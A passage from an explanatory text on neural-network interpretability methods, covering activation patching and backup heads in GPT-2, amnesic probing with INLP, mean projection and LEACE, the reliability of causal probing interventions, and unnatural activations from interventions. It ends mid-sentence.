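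The eight heads labeled "backup" also behave differently from one another. Four of them resemble name movers, but Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that three of these four have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. When they removed the name movers, another backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and one that had lowered the score gap by 0.36 raised it by 0.24 instead.

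### Why single scores do not predict group effects

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then treat the highest-scoring ones as a circuit. But the effect of patching a group is the sum of its members' total indirect effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more members. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets, and the scores for single heads include none of these interaction terms.

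In GPT-2 small, for example, removing one MLP lowers the model's score on the Greater-Than task by 0.374, and removing another lowers it by 0.517. The two drops sum to 0.891, but removing both MLPs together lowers the score by 1.107, because each partly compensates for the loss of the other.

For indirect object identification, removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the score gap by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is present, since removing them then lowers the gap by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the output towards the wrong name, and removing them raises the gap by 1.08. Whether these heads are helpful or harmful therefore depends on which other heads are active.

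### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues recommend measuring interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. This takes only one extra patched run per component, so that we can compare the effects of noising and denoising it. If the two effects agree, the choice of baseline doesn't matter for that component. A large negative interaction suggests that something else can perform the same function. A pure effect near zero with a large positive interaction suggests that the component depends on others.

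These readings are only suggestive. The heads that detect the repeated name and the two heads that push against the correct name all have positive interactions. When the researchers removed the heads that connect the repeated-name heads to the name movers, the repeated-name heads had smaller effects and the two opposing heads did less damage, so the same sign accompanied a useful contribution in one case and a harmful one in the other. A head's interaction with the whole model also did not predict which backups would respond when the name movers were removed. The researchers could interpret the signs partly because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do by removing them in groups.

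### Searching with interactions in view

Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring how much each remaining head matters with a set of main components present and again with the set removed, then ranking the heads by the increase. In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup name mover ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

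This test favours the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had also chosen the eight backups by their effects after removing the name movers. In a broader test on four kinds of mechanism, the ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The researcher also has to know the main components in advance.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, try to do without that knowledge. Their method, JuntaLearner, gives every attention head a score and uses the scores to draw sets of heads at random. It patches all the heads in a set together, measures the total indirect effect, and adjusts the scores to favour sets with large effects. The sets start large, so that a main head and its backup can be patched together, and then shrink to separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be drawn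 with them.

The method can also hold some later components at their original values so that they cannot compensate. The researchers explain this with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it first. Billy's rock would have broken it without her throw, so her throw seems to make no difference until we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits. When the researchers patched each group alone in GPT-2 small, the backups had a larger effect (0.74) than the name movers (0.14). When they averaged over runs that held other components fixed, the ranking reversed, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

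The comparison of rankings covers five tasks in each of three models. The removal score measures how much of the behaviour disappears when we patch only the top-ranked heads, and faithfulness measures how much survives when we patch all the others. Specificity is the damage to the target task minus the average damage to other tasks. All three measures give extra weight to small circuits, and higher scores are better.

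| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Total indirect effect of each head | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching, a fast approximation | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner does about as well as patching heads one at a time. Its lead is larger in the first row partly because the researchers chose those settings by the same scores that the table reports. The gain is clearer in the worst case, where specificity is 0.21 for the single setting and 0.12 for one-at-a-time patching.

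Training on sets did help the method itself. In the researchers' analysis of their runs, it had better predicted results than training on single heads on all three measures in all three models. Holding later components fixed, which was meant to stop backups from compensating, lowered all three scores in Llama-3.1-8B and in GPT-2 small, the model whose backups researchers know best. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improved specificity but lowered the other two scores.

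JuntaLearner's most practical advantage is speed on large models, because the amount of computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of heads. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while patching every head separately took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than patching.

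## What does amnesic probing show, and do its original findings hold up?

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a property of its input, such as a word's part of speech, by erasing that property from a hidden vector, whereas activation patching tests a chosen component of the network.

Elazar and colleagues reason that removing a property a model uses for a task should make the model worse at that task, so if removing a property makes little or no difference, it contributes little to how the model solves the task. They tested this on word prediction in BERT. In the main experiments, they edited the hidden vectors in the last layer, so only the step that turns a vector into a predicted word came after the edit.

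### Iterative nullspace projection

To remove a property, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed for removing gender bias from word vectors and classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden vectors.
2. Remove the part of each vector that the classifier uses. If the property has two values, the classifier has a single weight vector $w$, and the edited vector is

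$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w.$$

3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeat. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value.

After step 2, the score $w \cdot h'$ is zero for every input, so the old classifier can't tell the inputs apart. The vectors that score zero make up the classifier's nullspace, which gives the method its name. If a property has more than two values, the classifier has a weight vector for each value, and each round removes all of them.

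A small example shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose a hidden vector is $(q,\ q+p)$, where $p$ is the property we want to remove, $q$ is unrelated, and each is 1 or −1. A linear classifier can recover $p$ perfectly by subtracting the first activation from the second. Removing that direction replaces both activations with their average, $q + p/2$, which can be 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.5. A new classifier can still get $p$ right in three of these four cases by predicting $p = 1$ only when the value is above 1. A second round removes the new classifier's direction too, which leaves (0, 0) and so erases $q$ as well as $p$.

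### Two controls

Because erasure can destroy unrelated information, a drop in performance is hard to interpret by itself. Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls.

As a control, Elazar et al. removed as many random directions as INLP had removed. If this hurts task performance less than INLP does, they conclude that the directions INLP found were important for the task. If it hurts performance as much or more, they conclude that there is no evidence that the model uses the property.

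The gold-label control restores the erased property. It adds 32 numbers that identify the correct label to each edited vector, then retrains the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the original drop, but if it doesn't, the erasure must have removed something else as well.

They acknowledge that a full recovery does not prove the erasure removed only the labelled property, since the retrained layer might use the label to compensate for other lost information. Retraining with the labels attached to unedited vectors also raised accuracy three to four points above the original model's, so a full recovery has to exceed the original accuracy.

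### The BERT results

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties. Dependency labels give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. Coarse part of speech separates categories such as nouns and verbs, and fine part of speech divides those categories further. Named-entity labels mark names, such as those of people and places. The last two properties are whether a word starts a phrase and whether it ends one. BERT's original accuracy was 94.12% on the data for the first three properties and 94.00% on the data for the others.

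| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (majority rate) | Accuracy after INLP | After random removal | With gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00 (11.44) | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 (13.22) | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 (31.76) | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 (86.09) | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
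| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12 (59.25) | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09 (58.51) | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

The first four properties pass the random-direction control. But for dependency labels, INLP removed 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 73.78%. Much of the damage must have come from losing other information.

Erasing phrase boundaries slightly improved accuracy, even though a probe could detect them well. This is the study's clearest example of a property that BERT encodes but does not seem to use, at least in the last layer.

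Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance (a rank correlation of 0.085). This is weak evidence, because with only six properties a correlation had to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The method also removed more directions for properties with more labels, so the sizes of the resulting drops in accuracy are not comparable. The researchers avoid claims such as "dependency labels matter more than part of speech".

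### Predicting hidden words

BERT scored 94% in these tests because its input included the word it had to predict. During its original training, most of the words it had to predict were hidden behind a mask. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiments with masked words, BERT's accuracy before any erasure was about 57%.

For dependency labels, accuracy fell to 4.67% after INLP and also after random removal. By the study's own rule, this is no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels to predict masked words. The accuracies probably match because both procedures removed 820 directions from a vector with only 768 dimensions. Removing 820 random directions leaves a vector of zeros, so the model predicts the same word every time. INLP seems to have zeroed the vector too, since it changed the model's probabilities by the same amount as random removal.

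The other properties gave results similar to those for visible words, except that erasing phrase boundaries now lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends. Random removal lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

The best evidence that BERT uses part of speech comes from the kinds of mistakes it made after coarse part of speech was erased. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Of the 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks in the test data, BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 before the erasure and 3,982 afterwards. Random removal barely affected determiners and lowered accuracy on conjunctions by only five points. Losing track of which kind of word belongs in a gap would cause these mistakes, but general damage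 would not necessarily do so.

### Mean projection and LEACE

Two newer methods remove far fewer directions. Both work by making the average hidden vector the same for every value of the property.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposes mean projection. For a property with two values, this method calculates the average hidden vector for each value and removes the direction that joins the two averages. In the example with $(q,\ q+p)$, the averages are (0, 1) when $p$ is 1 and (0, −1) when $p$ is −1. Mean projection therefore sets the second activation to zero and leaves $(q,\ 0)$, which still encodes $q$.

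On word vectors, a single mean projection removed gender as effectively as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. Adding random projections after the mean projection matched INLP's overall effects on the vectors, which suggests that INLP's later rounds act much like random damage. However, a few extreme vectors can shift an average and make mean projection remove the wrong direction.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear erasure requires equal averages and nothing more. If the average vector is the same for every value of the property, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function. A linear predictor's average score for a group of examples with the same value is its score at the group's average vector. With a convex loss, the group's average loss is at least as large as the loss at that average score.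 If all the groups share an average vector, they also share an average score, so guessing that score every time does at least as well as the predictor.

This guarantee covers the kinds of loss researchers use to train probes, but not accuracy. Suppose an activation takes the values −1, −1 and 2 for one group and 1, 1 and −2 for the other. Both groups average zero, but guessing the group from the sign is right in four cases out of six. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a related point about measures of how well a score ranks pairs of inputs.

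LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. It replaces each hidden vector $h$ with

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden vector over all inputs, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The matrix $W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$ rescales the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, where $^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which undoes a matrix as far as possible. The matrix $C$ contains the covariances between the activations and the labels, with one column for each label, and $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of $WC$. LEACE centres and rescales the vector, picks out the part that correlates with the labels, scales this part back and subtracts it.

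For the vector $(q,\ q+p)$, the formula gives $(q,\ q)$. LEACE subtracts only $p$ from the second activation, while mean projection also removes that activation's copy of $q$. The average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for mean projection.

### The 2025 reproduction

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, 2025) repeated the BERT study with all three erasure methods. They tested only the first three properties because they could not get the original data for the others. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting unmasked words after erasure, with the random-direction control in brackets.

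| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.05 (12.31) | 12.31 (56.47) | 61.92 (89.65) |
| INLP, reproduction | 8.74 (4.67) | 14.60 (4.86) | 72.95 (90.21) |
| Mean projection | 79.49 (93.98) | 65.39 (93.85) | 86.87 (94.05) |
| LEACE | 86.82 (93.71) | 70.96 (94.01) | 90.18 (93.95) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing targeted ones for two of the three properties. The largest discrepancy with the original study is for fine part of speech, where INLP removed 765 directions, compared with 585 in the original. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute this difference to random factors in training the classifiers, which affect how many rounds INLP needs.

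INLP may have failed partly because the control removed too many dimensions. For dependency labels, the researchers counted 779 targeted directions, but many of these overlapped, so removing them eliminated only 629 independent dimensions from the data. Random directions almost never overlap in this way, so removing 779 of them leaves nothing. In the original study, BERT's accuracy was 12% after random removal left 30 dimensions and 56% after it left 183. If the control had left about as many dimensions as INLP did, between 110 and 122, accuracy would probably have been between 12% and 56%. INLP would then have passed for dependency labels and probably for fine part of speech too.

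Mean projection and LEACE pass the random-direction control for all three properties. They also do better than INLP on the gold-label control. Returning the dependency labels brought accuracy to almost 97% with either method, compared with 87% for INLP.

But the random-direction control is much easier to pass when a method removes so few directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed 12 to 45 random directions from vectors with 768 activations, which hardly changed the vectors. The average cosine similarity to the originals, where 1 means the same direction, was at least 0.96, compared with 0.80 to 0.91 after mean projection. Because mean projection changed the vectors considerably more than its control did, some of the extra damage could come from the size of the edit.

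A stricter control would erase a meaningless property. Elazar and colleagues tried this by assigning arbitrary labels to words and running INLP on those labels. This damaged word prediction more than removing random directions did, but less than erasing the real properties. They consider it an unsuitable control for word prediction because erasing these labels removes information about which word is which. Still, the result shows that removing directions chosen by a classifier can do more damage than removing random ones, even when the labels are meaningless.

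The reproduction supports the original conclusion that BERT relies on information associated with these three properties. It also shows this for dependency labels and masked words, which the original did not. There, mean projection lowered accuracy from 57% to 45% and LEACE lowered it to 48%, while random removal left it almost unchanged. But the original effect sizes do not hold up. For visible words, erasing dependency labels lowers accuracy by 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, compared with 87 in the original, and fine part of speech now has the largest effect. These results come from single runs on one model, although the researchers report that repeated runs gave similar results.

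The layer where a property seems most important also depends on the erasure method. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE only 17, so LEACE's result is easier to attribute to part of speech.

### From a drop to use

A drop in performance that passes the random-direction control shows that the model's predictions depend on the removed directions, but not that they do so because those directions carry the property.

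Suppose a network's output is the first activation of the vector $(q,\ q+p)$, so it never uses $p$. After one round of INLP, that activation becomes $q + p/2$, so the output now depends on $p$. After the second round, the activation is zero and the network fails completely. A researcher who looked only at the drop in performance would wrongly conclude that the network had been using $p$.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that INLP can fail like this even when the network stores the property in separate activations that predict it perfectly. This happens when the features the network uses for its task also predict the property for the inputs that are hardest to classify. A classifier trained to separate inputs by the property with the widest possible margin then gives some weight to the task features, so INLP damages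 those features. In their experiments, INLP lowered the accuracy of classifiers that did not use the property or made them start using it. As the correlation between task and property grew, INLP removed more of the task features, until some classifiers did no better than guessing.

Mean projection and LEACE avoid the errors that come from training a classifier, but they still affect properties correlated with the one being erased. To erase a property $p$ linearly, a method must make every activation's covariance with the labels zero. If $q$ correlates with $p$, any such method must alter an activation that stores only $q$. For example, a word's position in a sentence is correlated with its grammatical role, so erasing the role also removes some information about position. The gold-label control can reveal this loss, because adding the role back does not fully restore the position. But if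 the retrained layer can perform well without the lost information, the control will miss the problem.

### From no drop to no use

If removing a property causes no drop in performance, the inference that the model doesn't use that property is even weaker. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, using a task for which they knew which properties should matter. Each example replaces one noun in a sentence with another, and the model has to decide whether the new sentence follows from the original. "Ann owns a dog" implies "Ann owns an animal", but "Ann doesn't own a dog" does not imply "Ann doesn't own an animal". The answer depends only on the relation between the two nouns and on whether the context allows a more general or a more specific replacement.

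One version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, scored about 80% on the task. Erasing either property with INLP changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and erasing both changed it by 0.3 points. Erasing the correct answer itself lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. The output layer could still recover the answer from vectors in which a linear probe could barely find it, so INLP can't have removed the answer in the form the model used. In a second version of RoBERTa, erasing the answer lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.

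Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too few directions from highly redundant vectors. This is also a reason to doubt the result for phrase boundaries in BERT, which have only two labels each. They propose the reverse test, mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that INLP would remove. When they kept the directions for the answer, for the relation between the nouns, or for both properties together, accuracy rose much faster than with random directions. For the context property alone, it did not rise much faster, so that result remains unclear.

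Information can also survive in a non-linear form. Suppose a property is "yes" for the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and "no" for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The "yes" vectors and the "no" vectors both average (0, 0), so mean projection and LEACE change nothing, yet a later layer can recover the property by multiplying a vector's two components. Non-linear information also survives in real vectors. After INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gendered words from 100% to 49%, a small neural network could still identify the gender 85% of the time. After mean projection, the network's accuracy was 82%.

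*Shielded Representations* (2023) describes an erasure method that uses neural networks instead of linear classifiers to find what to remove. Elazar and colleagues had anticipated that such methods could replace INLP in amnesic probing. But Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a property from every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless researchers know in detail how the data was generated.

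A model's use of information can also be missed when the information is stored redundantly. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) explain that if a vector contains the same grammatical information twice, a probe may rely on one copy while the model uses the other, and an edit guided by the probe then won't affect the output. They found signs of such redundancy in BERT, where each half of a hidden vector contained almost as much information about a word's place in the sentence structure as the whole vector did. They then trained probes with random parts of the vector switched off, which forces a probe to use every copy. Edits based on these probes changed the answers of a question-answering model in which an earlier method had found no use of syntax.

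INLP is less vulnerable to copies within a single vector, because it keeps training classifiers until none succeeds. But copies can remain in vectors it doesn't edit, such as those of other words, and may let the model recover, much as backup heads can compensate for a missing head.

The model may also have used the property in an earlier layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest this explanation for phrase boundaries, and their layer-by-layer results for masked words support it. Erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy most at layers 5 and 7, and erasing phrase ends did so at layer 6. But later layers can restore a property erased early. When the researchers erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy.

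To prevent this kind of recovery, Belrose and colleagues erased the property at every layer, from first to last, fitting each edit to the vectors that the earlier edits produced. When they did this for part of speech in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. With an older erasure method that makes larger changes to the vectors, the loss rose to 3.24, which is worse than predicting words from their overall frequency alone (2.90).

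## Do the interventions change only what they are meant to change?

An experiment that edits a hidden vector supports a claim about one property only if the edit changes that property and little else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both completeness, which is how fully an edit changes its target property, and selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties. They did this for erasure and for counterfactual edits, which set a property to another value, for example by changing a singular subject to a plural one.

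### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Both measures use validation probes, which the researchers train separately from the probes that guide the edit. If the same probe both guided and evaluated the edit, an edit that changed only that probe's predictions would look perfect.

The validation probe reads the edited vector and gives a probability to each value of the property. Let $\hat{P}$ be these probabilities and $P^*$ the ones a perfect edit would produce. For a counterfactual edit, $P^*$ gives the new value a probability of 1. For erasure, it gives all $k$ values the same probability. The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Completeness is then

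$$c_{\text{counterfactual}} = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*), \qquad c_{\text{erasure}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, P^*).$$

The extra factor makes the erasure score run from 0 to 1, because the distance from equal probabilities is at most $1 - 1/k$. Suppose the probe assigns "plural" a probability of 80% after an edit. If the edit was supposed to make the subject plural, the distance from 100% plural is 0.2 and completeness is 0.8. If it was supposed to erase number, the distance from 50/50 is 0.3 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

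For selectivity, the researchers compare a validation probe's probabilities for a different property before the edit ($P_j$) and after it ($\hat{P}_j$):

$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{P}_j, P_j)}{m}, \qquad m = \max\big(1 - \min P_j,\ \max P_j\big).$$

Here $m$ is the largest possible distance. If the probability that some other noun is plural falls from 90% to 60%, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67.

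Averaging over the test examples gives overall scores for completeness, $C$, and selectivity, $S$. The edit's reliability is their harmonic mean, $R = 2CS/(C+S)$. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to zero.

### Erasure and counterfactual edits in BERT

Canby and colleagues tested BERT on subject-verb agreement. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", BERT should give "locks" a higher probability than "lock". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the non-target property was the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys". A model can mistakenly make the verb agree with that noun instead of the subject.

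The sentences came from Wikipedia. The researchers used 40% of them to train the validation probes, 40% to train the probes that guided the edits, and the rest for testing. They balanced the validation data so that the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were independent, since otherwise a validation probe could have used one noun to guess the other's number. They left the natural correlation in the data for the editing probes, as most researchers would have to.

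They compared six methods. Two erase linearly: INLP, the method from the original amnesic probing study, and RLACE, which trains an eraser and a classifier against each other. AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers but moves each vector to the far side of their decision boundaries instead of removing the directions. The other three shift the vector by a limited amount so that a nonlinear probe predicts the new value. The table gives each method's scores in BERT's last layer, at the intervention strength that maximised its reliability.

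| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erasure, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

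Erasure was the least reliable kind of edit, including in nearly all earlier layers. The nonlinear counterfactual edits did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. The gap between AlterRep and INLP is the most informative because both use the same classifiers.

However, the scoring somewhat disadvantages erasure. About 70% of the subjects were singular. If a validation probe gave singular a 70% probability whenever it could not detect number, a perfect erasure would score only 0.60. The validation probes were also nonlinear, while INLP and RLACE are designed to defeat only linear ones. With linear validation probes, both methods had higher completeness and lower selectivity, but the ranking of the six methods stayed the same.

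More reliable edits generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. AlterRep reduced accuracy from 98.6% to nearly 0% at most strengths. But the size of the drop can't be compared between erasure and counterfactual edits. A perfect erasure should leave BERT guessing, so it is right about half the time, while a perfect counterfactual edit should make it wrong every time.

The study covers one small model, one task and two binary properties. A selectivity of 0.78 means that the edit left the grammatical number of one other noun mostly unchanged. It doesn't measure effects on tense or word meaning. The two properties were also only weakly related. Among test sentences with a distracting noun, that noun was singular in about 86% of those with a singular subject and 71% of those with a plural one. Selectivity could be much worse for properties that nearly always occur together.

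### Why correlated properties are hard to separate

As the previous section explained, Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can rely on a correlated feature even when the property alone would be enough. For example, suppose a network's hidden vector is $(t, p)$ and its output is the sign of $t$, so it never uses $p$. The property we want to erase is the sign of $p$. Four inputs produce the vectors (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, −3).

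A probe that uses only $p$ classifies all four correctly, and the closest vectors are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights $t$ and $p$ equally does too, but every vector is about 1.41 from its boundary. Training that maximizes the margin will produce the second probe. When we remove its direction, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both become (0, 0), and the network can no longer tell them apart.

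One of the classifiers that Kumar and colleagues reduced to guessing with INLP was a RoBERTa model they had fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. They trained it on examples that either all contained a negation word such as "never" or all lacked one, so it had no reason to use negation. Erasing negation still reduced it to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure.

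Stopping the erasure early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, the researchers tested the classifier at the point where its accuracy began to fall. Changing the supposedly erased property in the text shifted the classifier's predictions by about 25 percentage points, although the classifier had not used that property before the erasure.

Canby and colleagues reply that such evidence covers only linear erasure and only models fine-tuned for a task. Researchers who test whether a model uses a representation, they argue, want to explain the model as it already is. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker because Kumar and colleagues kept the classifier frozen during their main INLP experiments, as amnesic probing does.

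Counterfactual edits also change things they are not meant to change. In Canby and colleagues' test, the three nonlinear methods were the least selective. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe this as a general trade-off, in which a more powerful edit can change the target more completely but may also damage more of what it should leave intact. They add that if removing either of two properties has the same effect on the output, the experiment can't show which one the model relies on.

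### "No value" and "another value"

Canby and colleagues attribute the low completeness of erasure to the kind of vector it is meant to produce, one that doesn't encode the subject's number. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a natural example of a plural subject, but no change gives a subject without number. The closest case is a noun such as "sheep", whose form hides its number. The validation probes were not trained on vectors without number information, so their outputs for such vectors are hard to interpret. BERT's later layers were not trained on them either, so any strange output might be caused by the unfamiliar vector rather than by the missing information.

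If we erase a property, we can predict only that the model will do worse, which almost any damage can cause. Setting the property to another value lets us predict a particular mistake, here "lock" instead of "locks", and random damage is unlikely to produce that mistake every time. A counterfactual edit therefore tests more directly whether changing a property changes the output in the way we expect.

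But the researcher then has to know what the output should be, which is easy for grammatical number and much harder for part of speech. Nobody can say which word BERT ought to predict if "and" were a noun. Erasure is still useful for properties like part of speech.

### Activations that no input produces

Swapping can create unfamiliar vectors too. In network A from the first section, copying $h_1$ from the input (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) gives the hidden vector (9, 6, 3). No input produces this vector, because $h_2$ is normally the sum of $h_1$ and $h_3$. The mismatch doesn't affect the output here, because network A doesn't use $h_2$ to compute it.

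*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates between natural vectors will eventually produce unnatural ones unless every combination of the coordinates' values occurs naturally. Suppose the natural vectors fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

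They also measured the problem in language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using three interventions: adding the difference between two groups' average vectors, replacing a vector with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and Boundless DAS, which swaps learned directions. All three produced vectors that differed from natural ones more than sets of natural vectors differed from each other. Copying a whole hidden vector avoids this where the edit is made, but later layers still combine the copied vector with others from the base input.

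Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave silent. In one of their examples, a network answers "A" if any of three units is active. One of these units computes

$$\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

and is zero on every natural input. The vectors for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn B into A, we add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B vector becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers "A", as intended. But only the normally silent unit is active, so the success reveals nothing about how the network recognises A.

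If we move the edited vector to the nearest mixture of natural A vectors, the network no longer answers "A". Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the divergence caused the original effect. But the nearest mixture is the average of the two A vectors, which the network does not classify as A either. An average of natural vectors can itself be unnatural, so restricting edits to such mixtures is an imperfect safeguard.

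### Distance does not reveal the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether bad interventions can be identified by how far they move a vector from the vectors a model naturally produces. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

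Distance was a poor guide to whether an intervention had worked through the right mechanism. When the models had to choose "he" or "she", two common distance measures rated a success through the wrong mechanism as more unusual than a genuine one only 21% to 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the model's choice through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger edit.

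A test that looks at later layers did better. It reruns the model while keeping each neuron in those layers within the range it has on natural inputs that give the same answer, and measures how much support for the answer disappears. The test worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

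Training an intervention can make unintended changes more likely, because the training will use any pathway that produces the desired output. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that were visible in single neurons. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through those pathways. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the natural signal was stronger, the share was at most about 7%.

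In unmodified models, no more than 0.8% of successes from standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their usual ranges, which suggests that these interventions rarely work through idle pathways. However, when the researchers barred DAS from the single main direction of variation in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on subject-verb agreement depended on out-of-range neurons. The check can also miss idle pathways. In tests with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% when the pathway used unusual combinations of neurons.

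One remedy is to penalise unnatural results during training. Grant and colleagues penalise Boundless DAS for moving away from the average natural vector with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In a small artificial task, they trained DAS on a version of the penalty alone, without the network's answers. The divergence was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and interchange accuracy was above 99% for both. The penalty reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, so it gives no guarantee. Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activity in later layers. In GPT-2 small, this cut the share of DAS successes that relied on visible planted pathways from over 98% to under 5% on the pronoun task. But when they barred DAS from the genuine direction, at least 92% of the remaining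 successes still used the planted pathways.

### Erasing along natural directions

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, apply a similar idea to erasure. They assume that natural vectors occupy only a small, structured part of the available space, and that edits which stay within it will do less damage to other properties. Their method trains a nonlinear probe and finds the direction in which each vector would have to move to change the probe's prediction. It then looks up the nearest natural vectors, works out the main directions in which they vary, and keeps only the part of the movement that lies along those directions. If $u$ is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, the edit is

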